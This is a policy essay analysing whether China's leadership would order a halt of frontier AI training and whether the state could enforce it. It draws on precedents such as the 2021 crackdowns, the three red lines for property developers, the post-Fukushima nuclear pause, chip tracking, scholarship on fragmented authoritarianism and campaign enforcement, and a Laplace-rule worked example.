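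For AI, the most telling detail is that regulators disciplined companies over their lending or treatment of merchants without interfering with their AI research. In June 2021, during the crackdown, the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, a language and image model. It had 1.75 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was one of the largest in the world. Alibaba's researchers were also building very large models.

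### Limits on property developers' debt

Property was worth more to China's economy than the other three combined. Construction, housing sales and the industries that depend on them made up perhaps a quarter of the economy, and local governments earned about 8.4 trillion yuan from land sales in 2020. But the leadership had distrusted the boom for years. Xi's slogan that houses are for living in, not for speculation, dates from December 2016.

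In August 2020 the central bank and the housing ministry called large developers to a meeting in Beijing and presented them with three limits, soon known as the "three red lines":

- Liabilities, leaving out money that buyers had paid in advance, could be no more than 70% of assets.
- Net debt could be no more than the company's equity.
- Cash had to at least equal short-term debt.

A developer that met all three could increase its interest-bearing debt by 15% a year. The limit fell to 10% for a developer that missed one, 5% for two and zero for all three. Only the last group faced anything like a halt, which applied to new borrowing rather than construction. At the end of the year regulators also capped the share of each bank's lending that could go to property.

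Regulators imposed the limits to prevent a financial crisis, not in response to a crash or scandal, and they caused much of the damage that followed. Evergrande, one of the largest developers, had breached all three limits and defaulted in December 2021 with liabilities of about $300 billion. Developers ran out of money with homes half built, and in 2022 some buyers refused to keep paying mortgages on unfinished apartments.

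Beijing began loosening credit for developers in November 2022, a little over two years after tightening it. Lending resumed, but the industry didn't recover. Sales of newly built property fell from about 18 trillion yuan in 2021 to less than 10 trillion in 2024.

This case shows that the leadership will tolerate economic losses far larger than those from mining or tutoring, but it's less clear that the leadership chose to incur them. Regulators were limiting debt, and they may well have expected developers to sell some assets and shrink in an orderly way. If so, the case tells us little about whether the leadership would halt AI, because that would mean accepting large losses in advance.

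### Partial pauses

| | New nuclear plants | Railways | Platform companies | Property debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How highly valued** | A target in the five-year plan; under 2% of electricity | National showpiece | Valued for growth, but already marked for regulation | Perhaps a quarter of the economy; distrusted since at least 2016 |
| **Trigger** | Accident in Japan | Crash that killed 40 people, and public anger | Ma's speech; concern about lending, data and the power of large companies | Fear of a debt crisis |
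| **What stopped and what continued** | New approvals stopped; existing plants and approved construction continued | New approvals stopped and trains slowed; services and much construction continued | Ant's listing, Didi's new registrations and new game approvals stopped; most business continued | New borrowing by the most indebted developers stopped; construction and sales were still legal |
| **How long it lasted** | 19 months | Under a year for approvals, probably; six years for top speeds | About two years; 18 months for Didi's registrations | Just over two years before easing |
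| **What resumed** | Coastal plants, under stricter standards; inland plants did not | Expansion, then top speeds | Most business, with more caution; Ant has not listed | Lending; sales did not recover |

A slowing economy encouraged Beijing to ease the limits on railways, platforms and property. The nuclear suspension ended once the government had the safety plan it was waiting for.

People who doubt that China would halt AI reply that these were partial pauses after visible harm. They are right that the pauses were partial. In every case the government stopped a particular activity, such as approving reactors or adding debt, and let the industry go on. It seems to have wanted a safer or more obedient industry, whereas it wanted crypto mining gone. China's planning agency called mining "extremely harmful", as Fortune reported, and no senior official spoke of nuclear power or high-speed trains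 like that.

The nuclear suspension was only partial, but this weakens the comparison less than it seems to, because a halt of AI training would be partial too. In that respect the suspension is a much closer precedent than the tutoring ban, which destroyed an existing business.

Duration is more of a problem for the argument. In all four cases the government had begun easing the restrictions within about two years, though some outlasted the main order. Stopping AI training until researchers can make it safe may take much longer, and these cases don't show that Beijing would halt an industry it values for a decade. The closest case is the halt on inland nuclear plants, which the government could do without because it could build on the coast.

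Beijing acted after visible harm in two of the four cases, the Wenzhou crash and the Fukushima disaster, though the harm from Fukushima was in Japan. With Ant and with property, it acted on a forecast of harm. It moved quickly in three of the cases, taking five days after the Fukushima disaster began, 18 after the Wenzhou crash and ten after Ma's speech. These dates show that a public reversal can be quick, but not how long officials had been worrying beforehand. The rules on Ant's lending must have been in preparation before Ma spoke, and nearly four years passed between Xi's slogan on housing and the debt limits.

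Both forecasts also concerned familiar problems. Regulators everywhere had seen companies collapse under too much debt, and Chinese officials had often dealt with businessmen who grew too independent. They have no such experience with losing control of an advanced AI system. If Beijing needs either a disaster or a danger it recognizes before it will act, it might not be willing to halt AI until an accident happens, though it could then become willing very quickly.

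The choice of cases is also biased, because people looking for examples of Beijing stopping what it values will find some and won't list the times when it had a reason to step in and didn't. For example, in 2022 investigators detained several of the people who ran China's national semiconductor fund on suspicion of corruption. The government punished the managers but kept the program, and in 2024 it set up a third round of the fund with 344 billion yuan, more than either earlier round. This is an imperfect test because corruption isn't a danger to the public, but chips are the industry closest to AI in what Beijing wants from it.

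### Giving ground to a rival

A more serious reply is that none of the four pauses helped a rival get ahead in a contest that China's leaders regarded as decisive. When China stopped approving reactors, it could burn more coal. It may have lost some export contracts by slowing its trains. Its internet platforms faced little foreign competition at home because the government already blocked Google and Facebook. Apartment blocks in Chinese cities had no foreign competitors.

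AI is different, at least in how Chinese commentators describe it. When American AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, the state-owned China Daily dismissed the idea as a "self-serving" attempt to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Chinese experts interviewed for *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) saw the American debate over whether to slow down as an argument between two ways of containing China. Officials who share that view would probably see a Chinese halt as helping the United States.

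How much China would give up by halting frontier AI depends on how easily it could catch up afterwards. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the leaders closely, for example by training on the outputs of American models. If American progress continued at its usual pace, a Chinese halt as long as the nuclear one would leave Chinese models about two years behind when it ended. China could then make up some of the distance by the same methods, since copying takes fewer resources than leading, so the loss would be serious but not necessarily permanent.

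Tegmark answers that the leaders would be wrong to think anyone can win the race to AGI. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose massively if either reaches the finish. He believes the race to AGI is a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. A government convinced of this would have no reason to mind falling behind in the race itself.

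Beijing would still have little reason to stop alone. When China suspended reactor approvals, it lowered the risk of a Chinese nuclear accident whatever other countries did. But if Tegmark is right about AGI, a disaster that began in California would reach China too, so a Chinese halt would remove only the danger from Chinese developers. His argument therefore supports a halt by both the United States and China far better than a halt by China alone. He also thinks a Western attempt to win would virtually guarantee that China races as well.

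A unilateral halt makes more sense against a danger inside China, such as AI that weakens the party's hold on information. The South China Morning Post column *Here's why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* pointed out that censors ban supernatural stories because they suggest forces that the party can't control. A Chinese platform had also withdrawn a chatbot that described the Chinese dream as living in America. But Beijing can remove or correct such a chatbot without stopping anyone from training the next one. The column concluded that China had to compete anyway, because other countries were in the race.

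The four cases suggest that if the leadership wanted a halt, it would begin with the narrowest activity it could blame. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said much the same in December 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, he rejected a general slowdown, saying "Development is paramount", but thought that restrictions could target systems able to exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross such a limit.

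## The argument that China could not enforce a halt of frontier AI even if it chose one

Some people think that if China's leaders decided frontier AI was too dangerous and ordered every developer to stop training more powerful models, the order would fail. In 2021, officials could close bitcoin mines by cutting off their power and tutoring companies by refusing them approval. To stop AI training, they would have to control both published research, which anyone can read, and chips that also do permitted work.

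The blunt version of the argument is that China could never enforce a halt of frontier AI. A more careful version is that a halt would work at first, then weaken as chips spread and training became cheaper.

### What a training halt would require

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sets out what a government would need in order to stop frontier training. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley, California, that favors an international halt, and he writes about governments in general rather than China. His plan starts with a compute threshold, a maximum amount of computing power that anyone may use to train a single model. To enforce it, a government would have to:

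- find the country's AI chips and move every large cluster of them into data centers that it monitors
- check that nobody in those data centers is carrying out a forbidden training run
- follow new chips from the factory, so that only monitored data centers receive them
- restrict research that would let developers build dangerous models while staying under the threshold

People could keep using existing models. Barnett focuses on training because it is much easier to detect. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips are enough to run it afterwards. If officials missed the training of a dangerous model, they would have to watch small clusters all over the country.

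The threshold would also have to apply to the state's own projects. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Chinese military follows commercial AI through its own science commission, which has teams in cities such as Chongqing and Shenzhen. An order from the State Council would not automatically apply to that work, so the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, would have to stop it.

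Some of these requirements are stricter than a unilateral halt would need. Barnett considers rival states that must convince each other they are complying, and worries that they will refuse to open military sites to foreign inspectors. If China halted alone, Beijing would only have to satisfy itself that the halt was being observed. It could order data-center operators to show it everything they run, and it would not need tamper-proof monitoring devices that a hostile government would trust. It would still have to find the chips and restrain the research.

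### How a government could lose the ability

Barnett describes four kinds of developments that could remove the option of a halt. Governments could lose track of the chips, or developers could learn to train dangerous models below the threshold. Someone could build a model that is already dangerous, which would force officials to control its use as well as its training. Or society could come to depend so heavily on AI, and AI companies could become so influential, that no government would dare to order a halt.

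He rates the influence of companies as reversible and the spread of chips as difficult to reverse. Progress in training methods and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo. Even deleting such a model would not be enough, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips. The best published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

The threshold is the part of the plan that weakens most over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. China's suspension of nuclear approvals lasted 19 months. After that long, a model that initially took 10,000 chips to train would need about 1,750 at the slowest rate and about 15 at the fastest, if the training run stayed the same length.

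The fastest rate would make a halt nearly useless within two years, while the slowest would leave time to lower the threshold and search for smaller clusters. A halt would probably also slow this progress by an unknown amount, because researchers test new methods by training models with them. Barnett concludes that a government would need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

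A ban on research may be the hardest part of a halt to enforce, since research ideas use no electricity and require no building that could be inspected. Barnett suggests that officials could track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, so a secret project would have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. But some could move abroad, and if AI systems learned to do the research, monitoring people would be much less effective.

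His paper offers only limited support for the claim that China couldn't enforce a halt. He believes governments can still restrain AI if they prepare soon, and he warns that they could lose that ability later. He also admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are.

### Who trains frontier models in China

The number of AI developers in China depends on which ones are counted. Wu's *Techno-Federalism*, citing a 2024 source, puts the number of companies developing AI models at about 50. Most of them are not at the frontier. Stanford researchers list more than a dozen organizations that openly publish high-performance models, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The list includes DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance, and start-ups such as Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the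 research group Epoch AI, covers six leading companies in its 2026 analysis of revenue.

Cost has been reducing the number of competitors. Caixin Global's *China's AI Titans Escalate Battle for Control of Digital Gateways* (2025) reported that by the end of 2025 most start-ups were giving up consumer apps for products aimed at particular industries, while ByteDance and Alibaba competed for the mass market. WireScreen (2026), a corporate data company, found that Tencent had invested in all five of the leading start-ups known as "AI tigers" and Alibaba in three. Officials could therefore reach much of the industry through a few big companies.

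A halt order that covered only today's leading AI developers might miss some companies. Meituan, best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible. If it is, the order would have to cover any large internet company with enough chips, whether or not people think of it as an AI developer.

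### Where the chips are

Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at about 2.8 million for China, roughly an eighth of the world total, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A halt would pose a different problem for each source of that computing power:

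| Source | ChinaTalk estimate (H100-equivalents) | How Beijing might find or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | Sellers' and customs records |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | Inspections, and pressure on resellers and buyers |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | Sales records of Huawei and about ten other makers |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | Orders to Chinese companies to stop renting |

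Other estimates are lower because they leave some of these sources out. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which does not count smuggled or rented chips. It also treats all Chinese buyers as one owner, so the figure doesn't show how the chips are divided among companies, which would matter a great deal to anyone enforcing a halt.

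Smuggled chips seem the most obvious way around a halt. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, though prosecutors have yet to prove many of those cases in court. The researchers calculated the rest from guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected. They also assumed that between 38 and 150 sellers were active in 2024, many of them handling small orders.

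However, the smugglers are breaking American law. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so the traders have had no need to hide them from Beijing. Chinese authorities recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI regards the gap as a sign of smuggling. The gap also suggests that the Chinese state has better records of these chips than the American government does. If Beijing ordered a halt, the chips' owners would have a reason to hide them, but suppliers, landlords and power companies would already know about the equipment.

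It's also unclear how much smuggled hardware could be used for frontier training. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia won't repair large clusters of smuggled chips, and that it is uncertain how well other engineers can.

Most of the computing power that Chinese companies rent is in Southeast Asian data centers that Chinese inspectors have no right to enter. But Beijing could punish companies such as ByteDance for continuing to develop frontier AI there, because they have managers, staff and property in China. ChinaTalk doubts that these companies could use foreign data centers for large training runs, since data takes too long to travel between the centers and China. One reader objected that the delay would hardly matter for training and that China's limits on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle.

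New chips should be easier to track because so few companies make them. Huawei, which has close ties to the state, has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power. Epoch AI expects shortages of advanced memory to limit Huawei's output for years. Beijing could tell Huawei which data centers to supply, or order it to stop selling chips altogether.

The largest data centers are easy to find. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia holds chips equal to 81,000 H100s and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Much of that estimate comes from satellite images, and provincial officials can find a building that foreign researchers can measure from space. But the site holds only about 4% of the computing power that ChinaTalk counted inside China.

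The rest is spread over many buildings. China had 633 large data centers and 14 national supercomputing centers in 2023 (Hanso 2025, *More Than Meets the AI*). Many of them do ordinary computing, and inspectors would have to work out which ones could train a frontier model.

### Models already published

Chinese developers have published many of their models as open weights, files that anyone can download and run. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese open models "unavoidable" in global AI competition. The Decoder reports that since early 2025, most new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, have started from Chinese ones. Fine-tuning means giving an existing model some extra training for a particular task, which takes far fewer chips than building a new one.

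A halt would leave all these models in circulation. Developers are also making them easier to run. Moonshot trained one of its models to work with less precise numbers, so it can run outside large data centers and possibly on personal devices, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

This doesn't defeat a halt on training. Barnett assumes that today's models are not catastrophically dangerous and would let people keep them. But if a much more capable model were published just before the order, and people could use it to automate AI research or retrain it into something dangerous, officials would have to police small clusters as well as large ones.

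Chinese developers publish models so regularly that a slow or widely rumored decision to halt would create a real risk of them releasing new weights before it took effect. Beijing could reduce that risk by banning the publication of new weights before it stopped training, which would be far easier than stopping people from using the weights once they were public.

### Regulators open to pressure

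Officials would also have to be willing to act against politically connected companies. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI that would begin with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, relies on national regulators that are adequately independent of politics. These regulators could stop training runs, withdraw licenses and break up companies that disobeyed.

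China has no regulator like that, and one would be hard to establish in a one-party state. Ministries, local governments and favored companies could all pressure an AI regulator. It might make small concessions, such as accepting an incomplete report or an easy test, until a developer was far past the limit.

Regulators' independence matters less when the leadership itself wants the halt. The regulators who blocked Ant's share listing and suspended registrations at Didi were not independent of the party, and Chinese companies knew that resisting them meant resisting the leadership. Enforcement could weaken later, when the leaders have turned to other problems and companies start asking for exceptions.

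China's nuclear industry shows that a regulator can do its job without being independent. The National Nuclear Safety Administration is part of a ministry under party control, but its staff have technical expertise, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors also work in the country.

Nobody plays a comparable role for AI. The internet regulator, the planning agency, the industry ministry, the police and several other bodies each supervise part of the field. Asia Society finds that none of them has both authority over frontier models and the skill to evaluate them. Institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory have more of that skill but can't order a company to stop.

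Companies may not cooperate either. The National Data Administration reportedly met resistance when it tried to list the data that companies hold so that they could trade it. Companies would have even less reason to help officials count their chips if the goal were to stop them from using the chips.

A compute threshold partly makes up for the lack of expertise. Inspectors would mainly need to check how many chips a company had used and for how long, which is easier than judging what a model can do. But compute is becoming a poorer guide to capability. DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 came close to the performance of much larger Western models with far less computing power.

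A government that relied on developers to monitor themselves would also be trusting companies in a fiercely competitive market. In 2023, security researchers reported that the Android app of Pinduoduo, a large online retailer, exploited flaws in customers' phones to collect their data. The company's internal controls had not prevented this, and an AI developer that wanted to evade a limit might face as little opposition from its own staff.

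### Local governments and the campaign against smog

Even a capable national regulator would depend on local officials, whose interests differ from Beijing's. The campaign against air pollution shows what can go wrong. In September 2013 the State Council ordered the region around Beijing to cut fine-particle pollution by 25% by 2017. The leadership fully supported the order and could see the smog from its own offices.

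But the provinces that had to carry it out included Hebei, which surrounds Beijing, and Shandong, and both depended on heavy industry for jobs and tax revenue. Local governments there under-reported emissions, disabled monitoring equipment and put off enforcement. In Xi'an, outside both provinces, environmental officials stuffed cotton gauze into air monitors to improve the readings.

Beijing eventually sent its own inspectors, starting with Hebei around the end of 2015. They bypassed the provincial authorities and reported to the central government, and local resistance weakened. By 2017 the region around Beijing had cut fine-particle pollution by almost 40%, well beyond the target.

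The campaign worked, but only after officials close to the capital had obstructed a clear order for more than two years. Enforcing a smog order late still leads to cleaner air, because the smog clears when the factories stop. But a training run takes weeks or months, so a protected company could build several new models during two years of obstruction, and closing its data center afterwards would not remove the copies of those models.

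Local governments also have reasons to protect AI companies. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* finds that private companies, rather than the state, drive AI development, and that local governments compete for these companies with subsidies. Shenzhen has pushed for rapid commercial use of AI, and Anhui province has a local champion in iFlytek, a speech-recognition company. Wu writes that most of China's data centers belong to local governments, state telecommunications companies or the big platforms, so a city enforcing a halt might have to inspect its own data centers.

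Some governments are also shareholders. WireScreen traced 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, from the national pension fund, with 7.4%, down to a district office with 0.1%. They held these stakes indirectly, through investment funds and partnerships, and the stakes may be too small to lead anyone to defy Beijing. But officials who supported a halt would be choosing to reduce the value of their own agencies' investments.

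Wu thinks Beijing always had the authority to regulate local governments but lacked "the capacity". He points to its practice of checking whether officials have met their targets without asking how, which encourages them to improve the figures instead of the results. But Beijing can also put its own priorities into the targets, as it did with the ban on new bitcoin mines, and it could do the same with AI training.

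The closure of China's bitcoin mines also weakens the analogy with smog. Local governments closed the large mines within weeks, even though some had courted miners. A bitcoin mine employs few people, while a steel mill employs thousands. AI data centers also need few staff, and during a halt on training they could still earn money by running existing models. Local resistance to a halt would probably be weaker than it was in Hebei, except in cities that had bet heavily on a single AI developer.

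### Finding a few large laboratories

People who think China could enforce a halt reply that it would have very few organizations to police. After the tutoring ban, a tutor could keep working in any apartment, but perhaps a dozen organizations train models near the frontier. Officials already know who they are, because companies that offer generative AI to the public must register with the internet regulator.

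Training is also harder to break into small pieces than mining. A miner with ten machines earns roughly a thousandth of what a miner with ten thousand earns, so the miners who kept operating after the ban could scatter and stay profitable. A company can't sell a fraction of a frontier model, and training a whole one takes thousands of chips working together for weeks. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers, which Barnett thinks would greatly help any government trying to track it.

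A halt of AI would have to be more complete than China's ban on bitcoin mining, which removed most of the industry. If one AI developer in ten kept training more powerful models, the halt would have failed, because the danger comes from the most capable model rather than the average one.

A private company would find it hard to keep developing frontier AI during a halt. It would have to hide thousands of chips, their electricity use and the work of well-known researchers from a state that watches its companies closely. A military laboratory or a favored national project would only need the state's permission. So in the first years of a halt, the most likely failure is an exemption granted by the leadership, which would show a lack of political will rather than an inability to enforce the halt.

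A halt would become harder to enforce if research continued. At the slowest rate Barnett cites, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 14 in six years. Enforcing the halt would then be much like searching for the last bitcoin miners in Xinjiang, except that officials would have to find every violator.

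## How political will and state capacity combine in a halt

A halt needs both political will and state capacity, and whichever is scarcer in a given case matters more. A leadership that halts AI training everywhere except in its own military laboratory could stop the laboratory too, but lacks the will. If a leadership wants to stop all training but can't find a hidden cluster of chips, it lacks the capacity. Scholars of China have argued for decades about which of the two is usually scarcer there.

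### Giving orders and reaching people

The sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power in *The autonomous power of the state*. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann gave the example of a "Red Queen" who can have anyone beheaded if they are close at hand, and many emperors were in the same position. A modern democracy can tax nearly everyone's wages at source, but its leaders can't simply seize an opponent's property.

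Combining the two gave him four types of state:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal, such as medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic, such as today's capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial, such as ancient Rome | Authoritarian, such as the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany, roughly |

Infrastructural power is close to what state capacity means here. Despotic power makes political will easier to act on, since no parliament or court has to agree first, but rulers who could ban anything may still not want to ban a particular thing. Despotic power helps explain how Beijing could suspend reactor approvals within days of the Fukushima disaster, but it doesn't make Beijing more likely to want an AI halt.

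Mann doubted that authoritarian states have both despotic and infrastructural power in full. He thought that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had probably given up some infrastructural power for despotic power, since neither mobilized its society in the Second World War as thoroughly as Britain did. He also expected interest groups in such states to compete for control of the state itself. An AI company in China with government shareholders might similarly use its ties to the state to seek an exemption from a halt.

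Much of a state's reach comes from techniques that society developed for other purposes, such as writing, coinage and roads. In Sichuan it came from the electricity supply. A state can therefore have great capacity to control anything that uses a lot of electricity and very little to control two researchers discussing an idea.

### Agencies that have to agree

In *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China*, Lieberthal and Lampton (1992) described Chinese government as "fragmented authoritarianism". Below the very top, they argued, authority is divided among bodies that often can't give each other orders, so a project that needs the consent of several goes ahead only after they have bargained. The economic reforms that began in the late 1970s increased this fragmentation. Local governments gained money outside the central budget, and officials who argued for a losing proposal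 no longer had to fear a purge.

On this account, fragmentation weakens capacity because agencies can bargain over how to carry out an order. It can also weaken will, because the leaders depend on the same agencies for information. If the industry ministry opposed an AI halt, it could tell the leaders that the danger was small or the cost enormous. But Lieberthal and Lampton didn't think the leaders were helpless, and they thought bureaucracies could still cooperate.

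Their evidence came mostly from economic agencies, one of six groups of bureaucracies they identified. Foreign scholars had little access to the security services or the military, and none had regularly interviewed officials of ministerial rank or above. A halt of frontier AI would involve the security services, the military and officials at that level.

The political scientist Andrew Mertha argued in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* (2009) that the rules of bargaining had stayed the same while more participants had joined in, including journalists, non-governmental organizations and officials from outside the usual circle. Xi Jinping has since centralized decision-making. To find out whether that had ended the fragmentation, Lim (2021), in *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?*, examined military-civil fusion, a policy of joining defense and civilian industry to strengthen both.

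Xi made the policy a national strategy and in January 2017 set up a commission to run it, with himself as chair. His predecessor had failed even to create a body linking the government and the military on the issue. But the planning agency, the agency that supervises state-owned companies, and the military still seemed to have different goals. About a dozen defense conglomerates had long controlled everything in their fields, from research to procurement. Lim thought it was too early to say whether Xi had overcome this fragmentation.

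Military-civil fusion resembles AI more than mining or tutoring does, since it concerns strategic technology and has Xi's personal backing. However, it requires agencies to build something together, so any agency that stalls delays the project. To halt an industry, the leadership may need only one agency that controls something essential, such as electricity or the supply of chips. Fragmentation among agencies would probably hinder a halt less than it hinders a joint project, except where an agency wanted to keep its own laboratory running.

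### Which orders local officials carry out

In the 1990s, local officials in rural China enforced some of Beijing's policies strictly and ignored others. O'Brien and Li (1999), in *Selective policy implementation in rural China*, found that officials pressed villagers to pay taxes, limit births and cremate the dead, but ignored rules against taking too much money from villagers or using force against them.

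O'Brien and Li traced the difference to how the party manages its officials. Each level of government supervises the leaders one level down and judges them against targets. Superiors can count births and tax receipts, but they have more trouble measuring whether a township leader bullies people. Officials therefore put their effort into what their superiors can count.

A state's capacity to enforce a halt depends on how the order is worded. Beijing could tell a mayor to cap the number of chips that any data center in the city uses for one training run, and inspectors could check it. If it told the same mayor to prevent "dangerous research", the mayor would have trouble proving success and little reason to try.

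O'Brien later questioned whether weak implementation is a failure. Drawing on the sociologist Zhou Xueguang, he suggested that China's central government announces far more than it expects anyone to carry out, and that the system depends on officials ignoring many instructions. Scholars who count each ignored instruction as a sign of incapacity would then be taking Beijing's announcements too literally, since Beijing might have enforced a neglected rule if it had made the rule a higher priority.

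On that reading, political will is scarcer than state capacity in much of Chinese government, and capacity is hard to observe because it shows only when leaders really want something done.

### Campaigns and swings

When Chinese leaders do want something done, they often use campaign-style enforcement, meaning short, intense crackdowns ordered from the top. *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016) describes a three-decade pattern of long, lax periods with few inspections, followed by short periods of harsh enforcement.

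In *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China*, Zhou gives an example from 1768, when rumors spread that sorcerers were stealing people's souls. The Qianlong emperor demanded arrests, and provincial officials produced suspects and confessions, many of them obtained by torture. When senior ministers reviewed the cases, they found no sorcerers, and the emperor called off the hunt. He could make the whole bureaucracy act, but his officials had mainly delivered the results he asked for.

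Political will can quickly supply some of the capacity a state lacks. In *Campaign-style enforcement and regulatory compliance*, Liu, Lo and colleagues attribute the effect of environmental campaigns to leaders mobilizing more resources for enforcement and shifting power among the agencies involved.

Some studies have found evidence against critics' claim that a campaign's results fade when it ends. In *Can campaign-style enforcement work*, Wang, Wang and Yin (2022) used regressions and interviews to study campaigns against straw burning by farmers in several provinces. They found that the campaigns reduced burning, and their evidence went against the claim that the campaigns have no lasting effect.

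*Regularized campaigns as a new institution for effective governance* uses confidential government data on individual companies to study the central environmental inspections. Before the inspections, companies with more economic influence broke more standards and received fewer penalties. Once the inspections became routine, this gap narrowed significantly, even between campaigns. This matters for AI because a halt would have to stop the companies with the most influence.

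In *Clean Air at What Cost?*, the political scientist Denise van der Kamp argues that when the Chinese state forcibly shuts or destroys polluting factories, it reveals weak capacity and poor control over its own officials. Made in China Journal's 2023 interview with her, also titled *Clean Air at What Cost?*, describes "blunt force regulation" as indiscriminate and inflexible, and as a way for leaders to force local officials to act after long failure. Van der Kamp's *Blunt Force Regulation and Bureaucratic Control* (2023) argues that the closures are aimed at the bureaucracy, and that they frighten officials into obeying Beijing more than they frighten polluters into meeting standards.

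Van der Kamp found from satellite data that blunt force reduced pollution in Chinese cities but badly hurt jobs, tax revenue and growth. She attributes its use to strong coercive power combined with weak oversight of officials, which is roughly Mann's trade-off between despotic and infrastructural power.

Her argument changes how to read the 2021 halts, because closing every mine in a province takes less skill than checking each mine's electricity use and emissions. A state can therefore be good at halting an industry and bad at regulating it. A halt of AI training that leaves existing models running is closer to regulation, because inspectors must tell permitted work from forbidden work on the same chips. Beijing could avoid that problem by switching off every large AI data center. This would take less state capacity but more political will, because Beijing would also lose the use of its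 existing models.

In *High Wire* (2024), her book on how China regulates technology companies, the legal scholar Angela Zhang offers an explanation for the swings. The top leaders set the direction but rely on agencies to notice problems. While the leaders favor an industry, regulators are reluctant to touch it, and abuses accumulate. When the leaders signal that they are unhappy, the agencies compete to show loyalty and may go further than the leaders intended. Investors panic, the economy suffers, and the leaders signal that it is time to ease off.

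If Zhang is right, Beijing's light regulation of AI today is poor evidence that it couldn't halt development. Agencies that now leave developers alone could crack down on them within weeks. They might also go too far, for instance by closing data centers that run only permitted models. The damage would give the leadership a reason to relent, so a halt that began quickly might not last.

### A worked example

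Simple arithmetic helps to show what the 2021 halts can add. The chance of a halt is the chance that the leadership orders one, multiplied by the chance that the order succeeds if given:

*P(halt) = P(order) × P(success if ordered)*

Someone who knows nothing about China's ability to halt industries could start with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The average of those rates is 50%, so they would give the first order to halt one an even chance of succeeding.

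Then the person learns that China tried twice and succeeded twice. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of two successes is *p*², so the person now weights each possible rate by *p*². The new average is the integral of *p*³ from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of *p*² over the same range, which is 1/4 divided by 1/3, or 3/4. In general, after *s* successes in *n* tries, the estimate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a rule that goes back to the French mathematician Laplace.

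The effect on the chance of a halt depends on the first factor. The two values below are illustrations and not estimates of what Beijing will do:

| Chance of an order | Chance of a halt before the evidence | Chance of a halt after it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 3.75% |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% |

In both rows the chance of a halt rises by half, but in the first row that is only 1.25 percentage points, and even perfect capacity couldn't take the chance above 5%. With will at 5% and capacity at 3/4, another ten percentage points of will would add 7.5 points to the chance of a halt, while another ten points of capacity would add half a point. Raising the scarcer factor has the larger effect, so someone who thinks Beijing is very unlikely to order an AI halt should hardly change their forecast because of what happened to miners and tutors.

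Political will can also change much faster than capacity. If an accident raised the chance of an order from 5% to 50%, the same improvement in capacity would be worth 12.5 points, ten times as much as before. This is an argument for building capacity before anyone wants to use it. Barnett takes this approach when he asks how governments could keep the option of a halt in case they came to think they needed one.

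### Where the example misleads

The calculation treats stopping tutors and stopping AI developers as the same task, though success at one is only weak evidence of success at the other. Counting each of the 2021 halts as half an observation could allow for this, and the estimate would then rise from 1/2 to 2/3 rather than 3/4. Counting both halts as successes is also generous, because tutoring continued in private homes. If the tutoring halt were counted as a failure, there would be one success in two tries and the estimate would return to 1/2.

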